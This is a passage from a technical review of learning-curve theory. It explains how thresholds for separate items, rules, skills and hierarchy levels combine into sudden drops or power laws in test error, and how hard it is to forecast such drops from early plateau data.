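The ±1 perceptron and the sparse linear rule each pose a single problem, so the error collapses once the learner finds the answer. But most datasets contain many separate things to learn. If each has its own threshold, the overall error averages many of these falls, and its shape depends mainly on how far apart the thresholds are.

### Memorising one item at a time

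*Learning Curve Theory* contains the simplest model of this kind. Each example is an item, such as a word, that always has the same label. The learner stores every item it sees and gets a test item right only if it has seen that item before. An item that makes up a share p of the data is still unseen after n examples with probability (1 − p)^n, so

average error = sum over all items of p(1 − p)^n

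In a single run, the error on each item drops from 100% to zero the first time the item appears.

If K items are equally common, their thresholds are all around n = K, and the average error is again about e^(−n/K), the exponential with a width of 22.

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the kth most common item is proportional to k^(−(1+a)) for some a above zero. With a = 1, the most common item makes up 61% of the data, the tenth 0.6% and the hundredth 0.006%. On average, these items first appear after about 2, 160 and 16,000 examples.

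After n examples, the learner has seen most items with a frequency above 1/n. The number of these items, k, grows as n^(1/(1+a)), and the total share of all rarer items shrinks as k^(−a), so the error is proportional to n^(−a/(1+a)). Novikov also derives the constant, which for a = 1 gives an error of about 0.69/√n, or 6.9% at 100 examples, 2.2% at 1,000 and 0.7% at 10,000. This is a straight line on a log-log plot, even though the error on each item falls suddenly. The exponents of 0.07 to 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues measured would correspond to values of a between about 0.08 and 0.54.

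Frequencies that fall exponentially with rank, rather than following Zipf's law, also produce a power law, with error proportional to 1/n. The total error shows a visible cliff only if many items have nearly the same frequency. Suppose half the data come from ten equally common items and the other half from 100,000 equally common ones. The error falls to about 50% within about 100 examples, is still 48% at 10,000, and reaches 5% only at about 460,000.

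### A hierarchy with a single threshold

A learner that only memorises can't handle an input it has never seen. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) studies a task that requires generalisation, the Random Hierarchy Model. Rules turn a label into an input over L levels. At the top, each label can turn into any of m different pairs of symbols. Each of those symbols can turn into any of m pairs of lower-level symbols, and so on. The learner sees only the label and the bottom row, which has 2^L symbols (or s^L, if each rule produces s symbols).

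The rules are random, except that no pair can come from two different parents. Pairs with the same parent are synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the label. A learner that identified all the synonyms at the bottom level could replace each pair with its parent, which would halve the length of the input. Repeating this L times would recover the label.

Synonyms can be found by counting how often each pair appears under each label, because synonyms share the same pattern of frequencies across all the labels. Suppose there are 25 labels, v = 25 symbols at each level, m = 25 rules per symbol and L = 3 levels. A given label can then reach the first pair of the bottom row by 25³ = 15,625 routes. These end in 625 possible pairs, an average of 25 routes per pair. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about √25 = 5, or 20%, so under a given label some pairs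 are about 20% more common than others.

To detect differences of 20%, the learner needs about 25 examples of each combination of label and pair, since random counts of 25 also vary by about 20%. There are 25 × 625 = 15,625 combinations, so it needs about 390,625 examples. The same argument gives, for any v, m and L,

threshold ≈ v·m^L

(If the number of labels differs from v, it replaces v.) The table shows the threshold for v = m = 25.

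| Levels | Symbols in the input | Threshold | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15,625 | 390,625 |
| 3 | 8 | 390,625 | 150 billion |
| 4 | 16 | 9.8 million | 2 × 10²² |

Each additional level doubles the length of the input and multiplies the threshold by 25. If the dimension d is the number of input symbols, the threshold grows as d^4.6, or in general as d to the power ln m/ln s. The number of possible inputs grows even faster, exponentially with d. With eight symbols, the threshold is only 0.0003% of that number.

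Counting equations against unknowns would have given a much lower threshold. For L = 3, each of the three levels has 625 pairs with an unknown parent, which makes 1,875 unknowns, and each label supplies one equation. The actual threshold is about 200 times higher because this method needs enough data to detect small statistical differences. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues point out that clustering pairs by their frequencies under all the labels at once would lower the threshold by a factor of √v, which is five here. They leave open whether ordinary training of deep networks can do as well.

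All the levels are learned together. Once the learner has grouped the bottom pairs, the remaining task is the same but with one level fewer, and its threshold is 25 times lower. The training set is already larger than that, so the learner can go straight on to the top level. All the rules are equally common, so thresholds don't vary within the bottom level either. The learning curve is therefore a sigmoid that starts flat, falls steeply and levels off near zero.

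Experiments with deep convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters at every position) confirmed this. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues defined the threshold as the training-set size at which test error drops below a tenth of the error from guessing. The measured threshold closely followed the formula for different values of v, m and L. They also replaced pairs with synonyms and measured how much the networks' internal responses changed. This sensitivity disappeared for all levels at the same training-set size. When they divided n by the predicted threshold, the sensitivity curves for tasks of different sizes overlapped, which suggests that a longer input moves the fall in error to larger training sets without making it narrower.

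The sudden fall in test error depends on the network and on the statistical clues in the data. A network with only one hidden layer needed to train on a fixed share of all possible inputs. When the rules gave every pair the same frequency under every label, even deep networks did little better than guessing after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

### Rare rules turn the sigmoid into a power law

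For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues guess that there are three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, which gives a threshold between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples. That is a plausible order of magnitude, but the learning curves of image classifiers are usually power laws rather than sigmoids.

Unequal rule frequencies could explain the difference. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, let the rules at one level follow Zipf's law and kept the others equally common. Suppose this is the bottom level, and each symbol uses its kth most common rule with probability f_k. A rare rule produces fewer examples, so the pairs it generates have a higher threshold:

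threshold of the kth rule ≈ v·m^(L−1)/f_k

With L = 3, the input contains four pairs, and an answer counts as correct in this calculation only if the learner has mastered the rules behind all four. The table is for v = m = 25 and a = 1, and it excludes lucky guesses.

| Rules learned per symbol | Training examples | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 85% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 63% |
| 5 | 630,000 | 31% |
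| 10 | 2.5 million | 13% |
| 25 | 16 million | 0% |

If all the rules were equally common, the whole fall would happen around 390,625 examples. Here it starts at about 1/16 of that number and ends at 40 times that number. With many rules, the later part of the curve approaches a power law with exponent a/(1+a), as in the memorising model. But memorisation can't be the cause here, because almost every test input is new.

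The power law begins only after a long plateau, whose length is set by v·m^(L−1), the threshold of a hierarchy with one level fewer. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart trained deep convolutional networks on two-level tasks with different values of a and m, and the measured curves matched the formula well. Dividing n by v·m^(L−1) made the curves for different m collapse onto a single curve. Moving the unequal frequencies from the bottom level to the top gave similar curves. In this task, the error therefore falls at a rate determined by the rule frequencies, after a plateau whose length is determined by the hierarchy.

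### Next-token prediction climbs the hierarchy in steps

The result changes when the model must predict the last symbol of the input from the ones before it, as language models do in training. As in real text, correlations weaken with distance and so take more data to detect. Here they weaken because symbols far apart share only a distant ancestor in the hierarchy. The model therefore learns the hierarchy one level at a time, starting with the nearest symbols, and each new level multiplies the length of context it can use by s.

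For the ℓth level, the threshold is proportional to m^(2ℓ), so each step needs m² times as much data as the one before. Each step also divides the reducible loss by about v^(s−1)/m. (Loss here is cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the model gave to the correct symbol.) Evenly spaced steps of equal height on a log-log plot follow a straight line, and its exponent is

log(v^(s−1)/m)/(2·log m)

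The formula printed in the paper has the ratio upside down, which would make the loss rise.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart tested this on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8. Each step then takes 64 times as much data as the one before and cuts the remaining loss to a quarter, so the exponent is 1/3. By their formula, the second level becomes learnable at around 22,000 examples and the third at around 1.4 million. When they varied the rule frequencies from all equal to a single rule per symbol, the long-run slope stayed the same, and only the local shape of the curve and the loss it approached changed.

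So a power law can come from rare items or from a hierarchy of increasingly faint correlations. In the second case, measuring how often different patterns occur in the data would not reveal the exponent.

### Staircases in kernel regression

Kernel ridge regression predicts an output by comparing a new input with the training inputs, using a similarity function, or kernel, chosen in advance. It also penalizes complicated fits. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. The target can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Hu and Lu (2022), in *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime*, explain that the method learns only the parts of degree below k when the number of training examples, n, is far above d^(k−1) but far below d^k.

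The error drops each time the number of training examples reaches roughly the number of unknown coefficients of the next degree. A polynomial of degree k in d coordinates has about d^k/k! coefficients of that degree. With 100 coordinates, this is 100 for the linear part, about 5,000 for the quadratic part and about 170,000 for the cubic part. If these parts account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the target's variance, the error falls to about 50% of that variance after the first drop, 20% after the second and zero after the third, with plateaus in between.

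A higher dimension makes this staircase more distinct. The quadratic threshold is about d/2 times the linear one, which is 50 times when d is 100 and 5,000 times when d is 10,000. The plateaus therefore get longer on a logarithmic axis, while each fall still spans a range of n proportional to d^k. According to *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024), Ghorbani and colleagues were among the first to derive the staircase, in the limit where n and d both go to infinity.

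Later work calculated the shape of each step. *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* (2022) shows that the error can peak at every step, as it does at n = d for the linear rule, if there is too much noise or too little regularization. The kernel's higher-degree part provides some regularization in addition to any penalty the experimenter chooses. *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (2022) proves that such peaks can occur near n = d^k/k!, and reports that its formulas matched simulations well even at sizes where the infinite limit should be inaccurate. The peaks and plateaus would confuse a forecaster who expected a single power law.

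The steps are distinct because evenly spread inputs make all parts of the same degree equally easy to learn. Equal frequencies play the same role in the memorising model. If the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, some parts become easier for the kernel to learn than others of the same degree, and their thresholds spread out. When the target's strength declines as a power law from the easiest parts to the hardest, the learning curve is also a power law. Real data usually vary very unevenly, so a clean staircase is unlikely outside artificial tasks.

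### Skills with their own thresholds

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the same idea to skills. They suppose that a network's abilities consist of separate units, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm. If the kth most useful quantum helps with a share of examples proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and each quantum takes a fixed number of relevant examples to learn, the reducible loss falls as n^(−a/(1+a)). The memorising model has the same exponent, but in that model one occurrence is enough to learn an item.

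"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tests its theory on a task called multitask sparse parity. Each input contains 100 random bits and a code that names one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own three relevant bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Knowing only one or two of the three bits doesn't help predict the answer, so partial progress on a subtask is difficult. The subtask frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1.4 (a = 0.4), which makes the most common subtask about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

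Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on between 10,000 and 5 million examples. The average loss fell roughly as a power law with the predicted exponent of 0.29. On individual subtasks, the loss stayed high until the training set reached a certain size and then dropped, generally earlier for more common subtasks.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, predicted the separate thresholds in a smaller version with 32 bits and five subtasks. A network trained on one subtask alone needed about 800 examples. With a = 0.6, the most common of the five subtasks makes up 59% of the data and the rarest 4.5%, so the thresholds should lie at about 1,350, 4,100, 7,800, 12,400 and 17,700 examples in total. A formula fitted only to the single subtask came close to the measured curves for all five. The networks' error fell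 even more abruptly than the formula predicted. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a few examples of a rare subtask as noise in the more common ones, and so needs more of them before it starts to learn.

In these tasks, the cliffs are almost invisible in the total loss. The hundredth most common of Michaud and colleagues' 500 subtasks makes up about 0.05% of the data. When its error falls from 50% to zero, the overall error falls by less than 0.03 percentage points, which is far too small a change to detect with a test set of 10,000 examples. A smooth total curve is therefore no evidence that every skill improves smoothly, and an experimenter has to test a skill separately to find its cliff.

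Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging broadens the fall. With 64 parity tasks of different frequencies, the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall in a typical task's loss. The horizontal axis was training time, not training-set size. In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined its own parity with one shared by all the tasks. The loss on one such task fell halfway when the network learned the task's own parity, stayed there, and then collapsed when the network learned the shared one. So the loss on a single skill can also fall in steps if the skill depends on parts with different thresholds.

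The predicted exponents are less reliable than the general picture. When Minniti and colleagues varied the number of examples processed in a single pass, the fitted exponents differed from the theory by 10% to 27%, and they depended on which part of the curve was fitted. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that on multitask sparse parity, the exponents for training steps and model size change with the settings of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. With the best settings, the exponents tended to lie between the predictions of the quantization model and a rival model in which skills are learned one after another.

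### Are there really separate skills?

All these models assume the list of items, rules or skills, and most also assume that their frequencies follow a power law. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive the frequencies instead. He treats possible inputs as points on a grid and randomly connects neighbouring points, where a connection means that the same function handles both. Each cluster of connected points is a separate subtask. At a critical density of connections, the cluster sizes follow a power law with a = 1 in six or more dimensions. Above that density, a single giant cluster dominates, and we can apply the theories that tie the exponent to the intrinsic dimension of the data.

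With a = 1, the data exponent is 1/2, provided each subtask is easy to learn once it appears in the data. This is higher than most of the exponents Hestness and colleagues measured. So Brill's model offers a reason for power-law frequencies, but at least in this simple form it doesn't explain the small exponents of real tasks.

The evidence from real language models is weaker still. Michaud and colleagues looked at individual predictions by Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. For some words, the loss dropped sharply at a particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most words depend on many quanta at once, which is hard to refute because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They also measured loss against model size rather than n, had only one training run per size, and concede that the sharp drops could be noise.

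They then tried to identify the quanta directly. They took 10,000 words or word fragments that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently, and grouped those that would push the model's weights in similar directions during training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the predicted 1.08.

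Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.2 or more, so they count this as agreement. But an exponent between 1.04 and 1.44 puts *a* between 0.04 and 0.44, and the predicted data exponent between 0.04 and 0.31. That covers most of the range seen in real learning curves, so the test was very unlikely to fail. The grouping method also assumes that each prediction depends on a single quantum, which they call unrealistic. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

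Minniti and colleagues recovered candidate units from a small transformer that learned to write numbers as English words. A simplified model built from these units matched 85% of the transformer's predictions. But number names follow a short, known procedure, and nobody has yet tested the method on ordinary text or checked whether different training runs produce the same units.

Novikov shows that a power law can also arise from averaging learners who each improve exponentially but at different rates, or from a single learner whose error has many components that shrink at different rates. These curves have the same shape as the one produced by rare items, and he concludes that it is practically impossible to tell from measured curves which mechanism produced them.

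## Cliffs measured in trained neural networks

In their main experiment on cliff-learning, Wang and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They kept its weights fixed, recorded its internal features for photographs from CIFAR-10, and trained only a linear classifier (called a linear readout or linear probe) on those features. Here n is the number of labelled CIFAR-10 photographs and excludes the huge set of captioned images used to train CLIP.

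### Readouts from pre-trained image networks

The readout's error started at 90%, the rate for guessing among ten classes, and fell faster than a power law until it reached 4.57%, the human error on these photographs. A network trained from scratch needed about 1,000 times as many labelled examples to do as well. Wang and colleagues ran 50 trials and plotted the medians and full ranges, so a single lucky training set can't explain the result. The readouts needed no extra validation images, unlike the networks that Wang and colleagues retrained in full.

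Across three CLIP models of increasing quality, the error fell more steeply at small n for the better models. At large n, the slope depended on the training method instead of the model's quality. Linear readouts levelled off, networks with all their weights retrained improved at the same rate as networks trained from scratch, and two-layer readouts improved at the same rate as a nearest-neighbour method. Someone who measured only large training sets would therefore see parallel lines at different heights, but not the earlier cliff that produced the gaps between them.

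Pre-training doesn't always produce a cliff. A linear readout from BeIT, a network trained to fill in hidden patches of images, showed no cliff on the same CIFAR-10 task. CLIP's readout stayed close to a power law on SVHN, a set of house-number photos. Captions often mention cats and ships but seldom the digits on a house, so CLIP's features may suit CIFAR-10 better than SVHN. That would fit the idea that cliffs depend on the match between prior and task, though nobody measured the match separately.

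When Wang and colleagues retrained all of CLIP's weights on SVHN, the error was lower than for a network trained from scratch but fell at a similar rate as the training set grew. They infer that the error must have fallen more steeply below the measured range of n. But it could also have started falling at a smaller n and at the ordinary rate, which would produce the same gap.

### Later tests on images and text

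Two later studies looked for the same bend on many more tasks. One of them, *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023), covered 16 image-classification datasets and 10 object-detection datasets. On log-log axes, the plot of error was curved when there were only a few images per class and straightened as data was added, at a point that differed between datasets. In one example, a power law fitted to the early points predicted that reaching a target accuracy would take 12 times as much data as it actually did.

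The size of the bend varied a lot between datasets. For most of the classification datasets, Jain and colleagues fitted curves to training sets with one to five images per class and predicted the accuracy at larger sizes. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, the power law's predictions were off by 10.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.0 for a formula that allows a bend. On a dataset of flowers, the power law's average error was only 1.0 point.

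The evidence for language models comes from Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*. They fine-tuned 30 models on translation, summarisation and instruction-following, with training sets that doubled from 200 examples to about 1.6 million. They searched for good settings and trained on three random subsets at each size. On log-log axes the test loss fell slowly at first, then more steeply, and finally in a roughly straight line. Their formula for the curve is

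test loss = B/(D + n^β) + E

where D expresses how much the model already knew about the task from pre-training, and B, β and E are constants. It fitted much better than a power law with the same number of constants, with an average error of 0.007 in the logarithm of the loss compared with 0.036.

However, the formula describes a gentle shoulder. The local exponent of its reducible part rises from zero towards β, so the fall is never steeper than the power law that follows. The shoulder's width is 81^(1/β), which is 81 for β = 1 and 6,561 for β = 1/2. Lin and colleagues therefore confirm that fine-tuning curves can be concave at small n, but their results don't show a sudden collapse.

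The earlier transfer study, *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), found only power laws. Its smallest training sets contained more than 300,000 characters, which both Wang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues consider too many to show the bend. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) also reports a power law as the amount of fine-tuning data grows. Such a result contradicts the studies that found a bend only if it includes training sets small enough to show one.

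### Running parities of a bit string

Ma (2026), in *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, measured thresholds more directly, using an artificial task with an exact rule. A small Transformer with 27,000 weights receives a string of random bits and must output 1 at each position if the number of ones so far is odd, and 0 if it is even. For the bits 1011, the correct outputs are 1, 1, 0 and 1, after a fixed 0 at the start. Ma counts that 0 in the length, so a string of length 12 has 11 random bits, which gives 2,048 possible strings.

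Each run drew its own training set and trained for 120 epochs, or passes through that set. A run counted as successful if, at any epoch, it got every position right on at least 80% of the held-out strings. Ma then fitted a logistic curve:

share of successful runs = 1/(1 + (c/n)^(1/w))

Here c is the threshold, where half the runs succeed, and w is the width of the rise, measured in the natural logarithm of n. The share of successful runs climbs from 10% to 90% as n grows by a factor of 81^w. The table also includes a convolutional network that Ma tested for comparison.

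| Network | String length | Possible strings | Threshold | w | Growth in n from 10% to 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 12 | 2,048 | 349 | 0.09 | 1.5-fold |
| Transformer | 12 | 2,048 | 1,111 | 0.26 | 3.1-fold |
| Transformer | 16 | 32,768 | about 2,600 | 0.24 | 2.9-fold |
| Transformer | 20 | 524,288 | about 9,300 | 0.57 | 12-fold |

From length 12 to length 20, the Transformer's threshold rises about eightfold, while the number of possible strings rises 256-fold. A higher dimension increases the number of examples needed here, but it doesn't make the rise in success narrower. At length 20, success goes from 10% at about 2,700 examples to 90% at about 33,000. In the ±1 perceptron, by contrast, the transition gets narrower relative to its threshold as the dimension grows. Three lengths are too few to rule out a jump in the limit of infinite length, but these results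 show no sign of one.

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) describes a much larger test of this kind, on modular arithmetic with 13 primes, ten training fractions (shares of the full arithmetic table) and 50 seeds for each combination. The curves for different primes cross near a common training fraction, as physicists would expect if the transition sharpens with size. But these curves show a property of the network's internal representations, not its test error.

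Part of the sharpness in Ma's results comes from scoring whole strings instead of single bits. If mistakes at different positions were independent, getting 80% of whole strings right would take about 98% single-bit accuracy at length 12 and 99% at length 20, so the criterion is slightly stricter for longer strings. In the length-12 runs, the share of fully correct strings was close to the twelfth power of the single-bit accuracy (correlation 0.989). Single-bit accuracy also changed in jumps, but smaller ones.

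### Abrupt runs with scattered thresholds

The fitted widths measure how much the amount of data needed varies between runs, not how suddenly any one run learns. In Ma's example runs, the convolutional network improves gradually over the epochs and the Transformer improves abruptly. Yet the convolutional network has the narrower threshold, because the amount of data it needs varies less between runs.

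An abrupt change within a run happens over training time, with n fixed, and its timing can vary widely between runs. When Ma trained 16 Transformers on the same 1,280 strings of length 12, they first reached the 80% mark between epochs 65 and 337. With a limit of 120 epochs, some of these runs would therefore count as successes and others as failures. Among 1,200 runs that shared one training set of 1,280 strings, 21% did not reach the mark within 150 epochs. The seed alone can determine the outcome here, whereas for the noiseless linear rule all the variation between runs comes from the training examples.

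Ma drew a new training set for every run, so the scan shows only the spread across runs, not how steeply a single run's error falls with n. Measuring that would require keeping the seed fixed and adding examples to the same training set.

The threshold also depends on counting a run that succeeds at any epoch. Most of the Transformers later lost much of their accuracy, and many then regained it. Of the 1,200 runs, 79% reached the mark at some point, but no more than 47% were above it at epoch 150. If success meant being accurate at the end, the threshold for that training set would be above 1,280 examples. (A lower learning rate after the first success helped. In a separate comparison, 79 of 84 runs then ended with high accuracy, compared with 59 of 84 at a constant rate.)

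### What a fixed training budget leaves open

Because training is limited to 120 epochs, the scan varies the number of weight updates along with the amount of data. The network updates its weights once per batch of 128 strings, so it makes at most 240 updates with 256 examples and about 1,080 with 1,111.

Ma's other experiments suggest that networks can learn the rule from far fewer examples if they train for longer. After about 4,000 updates, Transformers trained on 256 strings of length 12 got the last four positions almost entirely right on unseen strings. Those trained on 64 strings did no better than chance at those positions, even though they fitted every training example. This measurement used one shared training set and a different score, so it doesn't directly replace the threshold of 1,111.

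Gaussian elimination, a method for solving linear equations, could already recover the rule exactly from the 64 training strings. This calculation assumes that every output is the parity of some set of input bits.

A companion paper, *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States in Parity Learning* (Ma, 2026), makes a weaker assumption. It splits the 11 bits into the first five and the last six, and assumes only that each output is the product of a sign for the first part and a sign for the second. There are 32 possible first parts and 64 possible second parts, and each training example links a first part to a second part. Once the examples connect all 96 parts, the rule is determined. Starting from 64 examples, adding about 205 random ones connected all the parts half the time. With 1,280 examples, 24 Transformers still took between 51 and 168 epochs to reach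 80% accuracy, so the remaining delay came from training.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) shows that a fixed budget of training steps can mislead. A Transformer has to find the parity of a hidden half of the input bits, with no intermediate outputs. With 18 bits, elimination would need about 20 examples. The table gives the Transformer's average accuracy on new inputs, first with at most 10,000 training steps and then with a limit proportional to n, which allows about 320 passes through the data at every size.

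| Training examples | Accuracy, at most 10,000 steps | Accuracy, limit proportional to n |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 54% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 76% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 55% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 50% | 100% |
| 240,000 | – | 100% |

With the fixed limit, the network ran out of time at 80,000 examples, where its accuracy on its own training set was only 51%. This is why more data seems to make the task impossible. When the limit grew with the data, accuracy jumped from 61% at 24,000 examples to 100% at 80,000. Paren measured no sizes in between, so the jump could be much narrower.

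The two limits are identical at 8,000 examples, so the five-point difference in accuracy there gives a rough idea of the scatter in these averages, which come from as few as five runs. Some cases remain unresolved even with a higher limit. With 22 bits, 240,000 examples and up to 300,000 steps, accuracy reached only 70%, and the network still hadn't fitted its training data.

Sometimes the threshold is a boundary between fast and slow learning. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports experiments on whole-number arithmetic in which every network fitted its training data within 1,500 steps. With enough different integers in the training set, accuracy on new ones reached 90% at about the same time. With fewer, it rose slowly over tens of thousands of steps or stayed below 90% for the whole run. The threshold can also depend on how the task is written. In these experiments,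 it was between 4,000 and 8,000 integers in base 8 but near 500 in base 6, about a tenfold difference.

### The variety of training tasks

A related threshold concerns in-context learning, in which a model works out a new rule from examples in its input without changing its weights. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied it in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* using Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current one. They chose a fixed set of K chains, each with its own table of probabilities for ten symbols, and trained a two-layer Transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from those chains.

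The network can solve this task in two ways. It can identify which of the K chains produced a sequence and recall that chain's table, which fails on a new chain. Or it can count what has followed the current symbol earlier in the same sequence, which works for any chain. The network never learned the counting method with fewer than about 94 chains, but learned it abruptly with more.

The change was close to all-or-nothing. With K = 94, some of the 64 seeds learned to count early in training, while others still hadn't after 50,000 steps. To compare runs at different values of K, Gibson and colleagues aligned each seed's curve at its own threshold. The aligned curves rose steeply, and few networks ended up in between.

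K, the number of chains used in training, is separate from n, the number of training sequences. An experimenter can generate millions of sequences from 50 chains, and the network may still fail on a 51st. This failure appears only when the test includes new chains. Ordinary test error uses fresh sequences from the same 50 chains, on which a network that has memorised the chains predicts better than one that counts.

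Similar transitions occur in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a consistent shift from memorising to generalising as task variety increases, including on linear regression and drawing balls from urns. In a simplified model of linear regression, the transition should in theory occur when the number of different training tasks equals the input dimension. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that this transition remains when the training tasks share some structure, and that its location doesn't depend on which tasks the test uses.

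In the Markov-chain experiments, the threshold of 94 depends on how quickly the network learns each of the two methods. Memorising takes longer as K grows, while learning to count takes about the same time for any K above the threshold. Whichever method starts to work first leaves less error for the other to reduce. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the learning speeds. Slowing down the part of the network that learns to count roughly doubled the threshold. Labelling each sequence with its chain made memorising easier and raised the threshold tenfold.

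Above a second threshold, at roughly 7,000 chains, the network apparently can't store all the tables. Gibson and colleagues estimated this threshold by extrapolating how long networks took to start memorising. Extrapolating from the share of chains memorised gave about 5,000 instead. Between 94 chains and this upper threshold, networks first learn to count and eventually switch to memorising, so whether they can handle a new chain depends on when training stops.

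## What an early, flat curve reveals about the fall to come

Suppose we have measured a learning curve only on its plateau and want to predict whether the error will fall, at what training-set size, and how far. Much of what we can predict depends on whether the plateau is exactly flat. In the two-class Gaussian model, it slopes very slightly, and a large enough test set can detect the slope.

### Detecting progress on a plateau

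While the error is still close to one half, the formula that Wang and colleagues found for this model reduces to

error ≈ ½ − s²·√(n/(2πd))

where s is the distance from the midpoint to each class centre. With s = 1, a million inputs and 100 training examples, the error is 49.6%, which is 0.4 percentage points better than guessing. A test set of m examples has a standard error of about 0.5/√m, so this gap equals two standard errors when

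m = 2πd/(ns⁴)

or about 63,000 test examples. Even then, the measured gap will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Quadrupling the test set makes detection nearly certain.

The required test set size m is inversely proportional to the number of training examples n, so using ten times as many training examples cuts m to 6,300. The total is smallest with an even split, about 2,500 examples for training and 2,500 for testing. A forecaster with 5,000 labelled examples therefore has a fair chance of seeing that the task is learnable if they split them evenly, but not if they put 4,900 in the test set.

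### What the slope identifies

The gap depends on s and d only through the ratio s⁴/d. Suppose the forecaster measures the gap perfectly and finds that s⁴/d is one millionth. All three tasks in this table have that ratio.

| Training examples | s = 1, d = 1 million | s = 2, d = 16 million | s = 3, d = 81 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.6% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| 10,000 | 46.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
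| 100,000 | 38.1% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| 1 million | 24% | 19% | 17% |
| 10 million | 17% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| No limit | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.135% |

From the early data, the forecaster can predict that the error will be well below 50% by a million examples, but not whether it will level off at 16% or at 0.1%, or how steeply it will fall. Between one million and ten million examples, the error drops by less than a third in the first task and more than tenfold in the last.

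If the inputs had independent noise of equal strength, the forecaster could count them to get d and then solve for s. Real inputs are usually correlated, so their number is a poor estimate of the effective d. The forecaster could also use the scatter between training sets to distinguish d from s, because the gap has a standard deviation of s/√(2πd) across runs. For the first task this is 0.04 percentage points, and measuring it would take more than a million test examples per run.

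### Jumps without a warning

A slope on the plateau is not guaranteed. In the periodic perceptron of Benatti and colleagues, whose answer alternates between yes and no across parallel stripes, the predicted error just before the jump is 0.49999 at frequency 3. A gap of 0.00001 would take ten billion test examples to detect at two standard errors. (The unrounded gap is about half as large, so the true number is closer to 40 billion.)

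Even a perfect measurement of this curve would not locate the jump. The error falls slowly and smoothly until 3.21 examples per weight, and for a message-passing learner it continues to do so well past that point. The jump happens at 3.21 because, among the students that fit the data, those closely aligned with the teacher start to outnumber the barely aligned ones. The error of the barely aligned students doesn't change in any special way there. Someone who knows the frequency can still calculate the threshold.

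### Fitting power laws and sigmoids

The usual way to forecast test error is to fit a formula to the measured curve and extend it. A power law fitted to a plateau predicts more plateau, and its error bars can be misleading. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty in the exponent matters more the further a forecast reaches, in proportion to the logarithm of the distance. If the exponent has a standard error of 0.02, for example, the forecast is uncertain by about 5% at ten times the largest measured size and by 15% at a thousand times. But this calculation assumes that the power law continues, so the error bars don't allow for a cliff.

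A sigmoid in log n does allow for one:

error = E + (½ − E)/(1 + (n/c)^β)

Let E be the final test error, c the training-set size at which the error has fallen halfway from ½ to E, and β the steepness of the fall. On the plateau, the error at training-set size n is below ½ by approximately (½ − E)·(n/c)^β. Measuring this gap at several sizes gives β, but E and c appear only in the combination (½ − E)·c^(−β). An early fall to a high final error can therefore start the same way as a later fall to zero.

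This is a general weakness of S-shaped curves. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) examines forecasts of quantities that grow over time, such as epidemics. Early data give a good estimate of the initial growth rate but very little information about the midpoint or the final level. In one of the paper's examples, growth is exactly exponential until the curve reaches half its final level, so even infinitely many noise-free measurements before that point can't determine the final level. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. A formula with fewer constants gives a definite answer, but they call this "spurious certainty" if the early data don't support the choice of formula.

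According to *Forecasting* (2020), fitted S-curves tend to flatten as early and as low as the data allow. On a learning curve, this bias would make the predicted final error too high.

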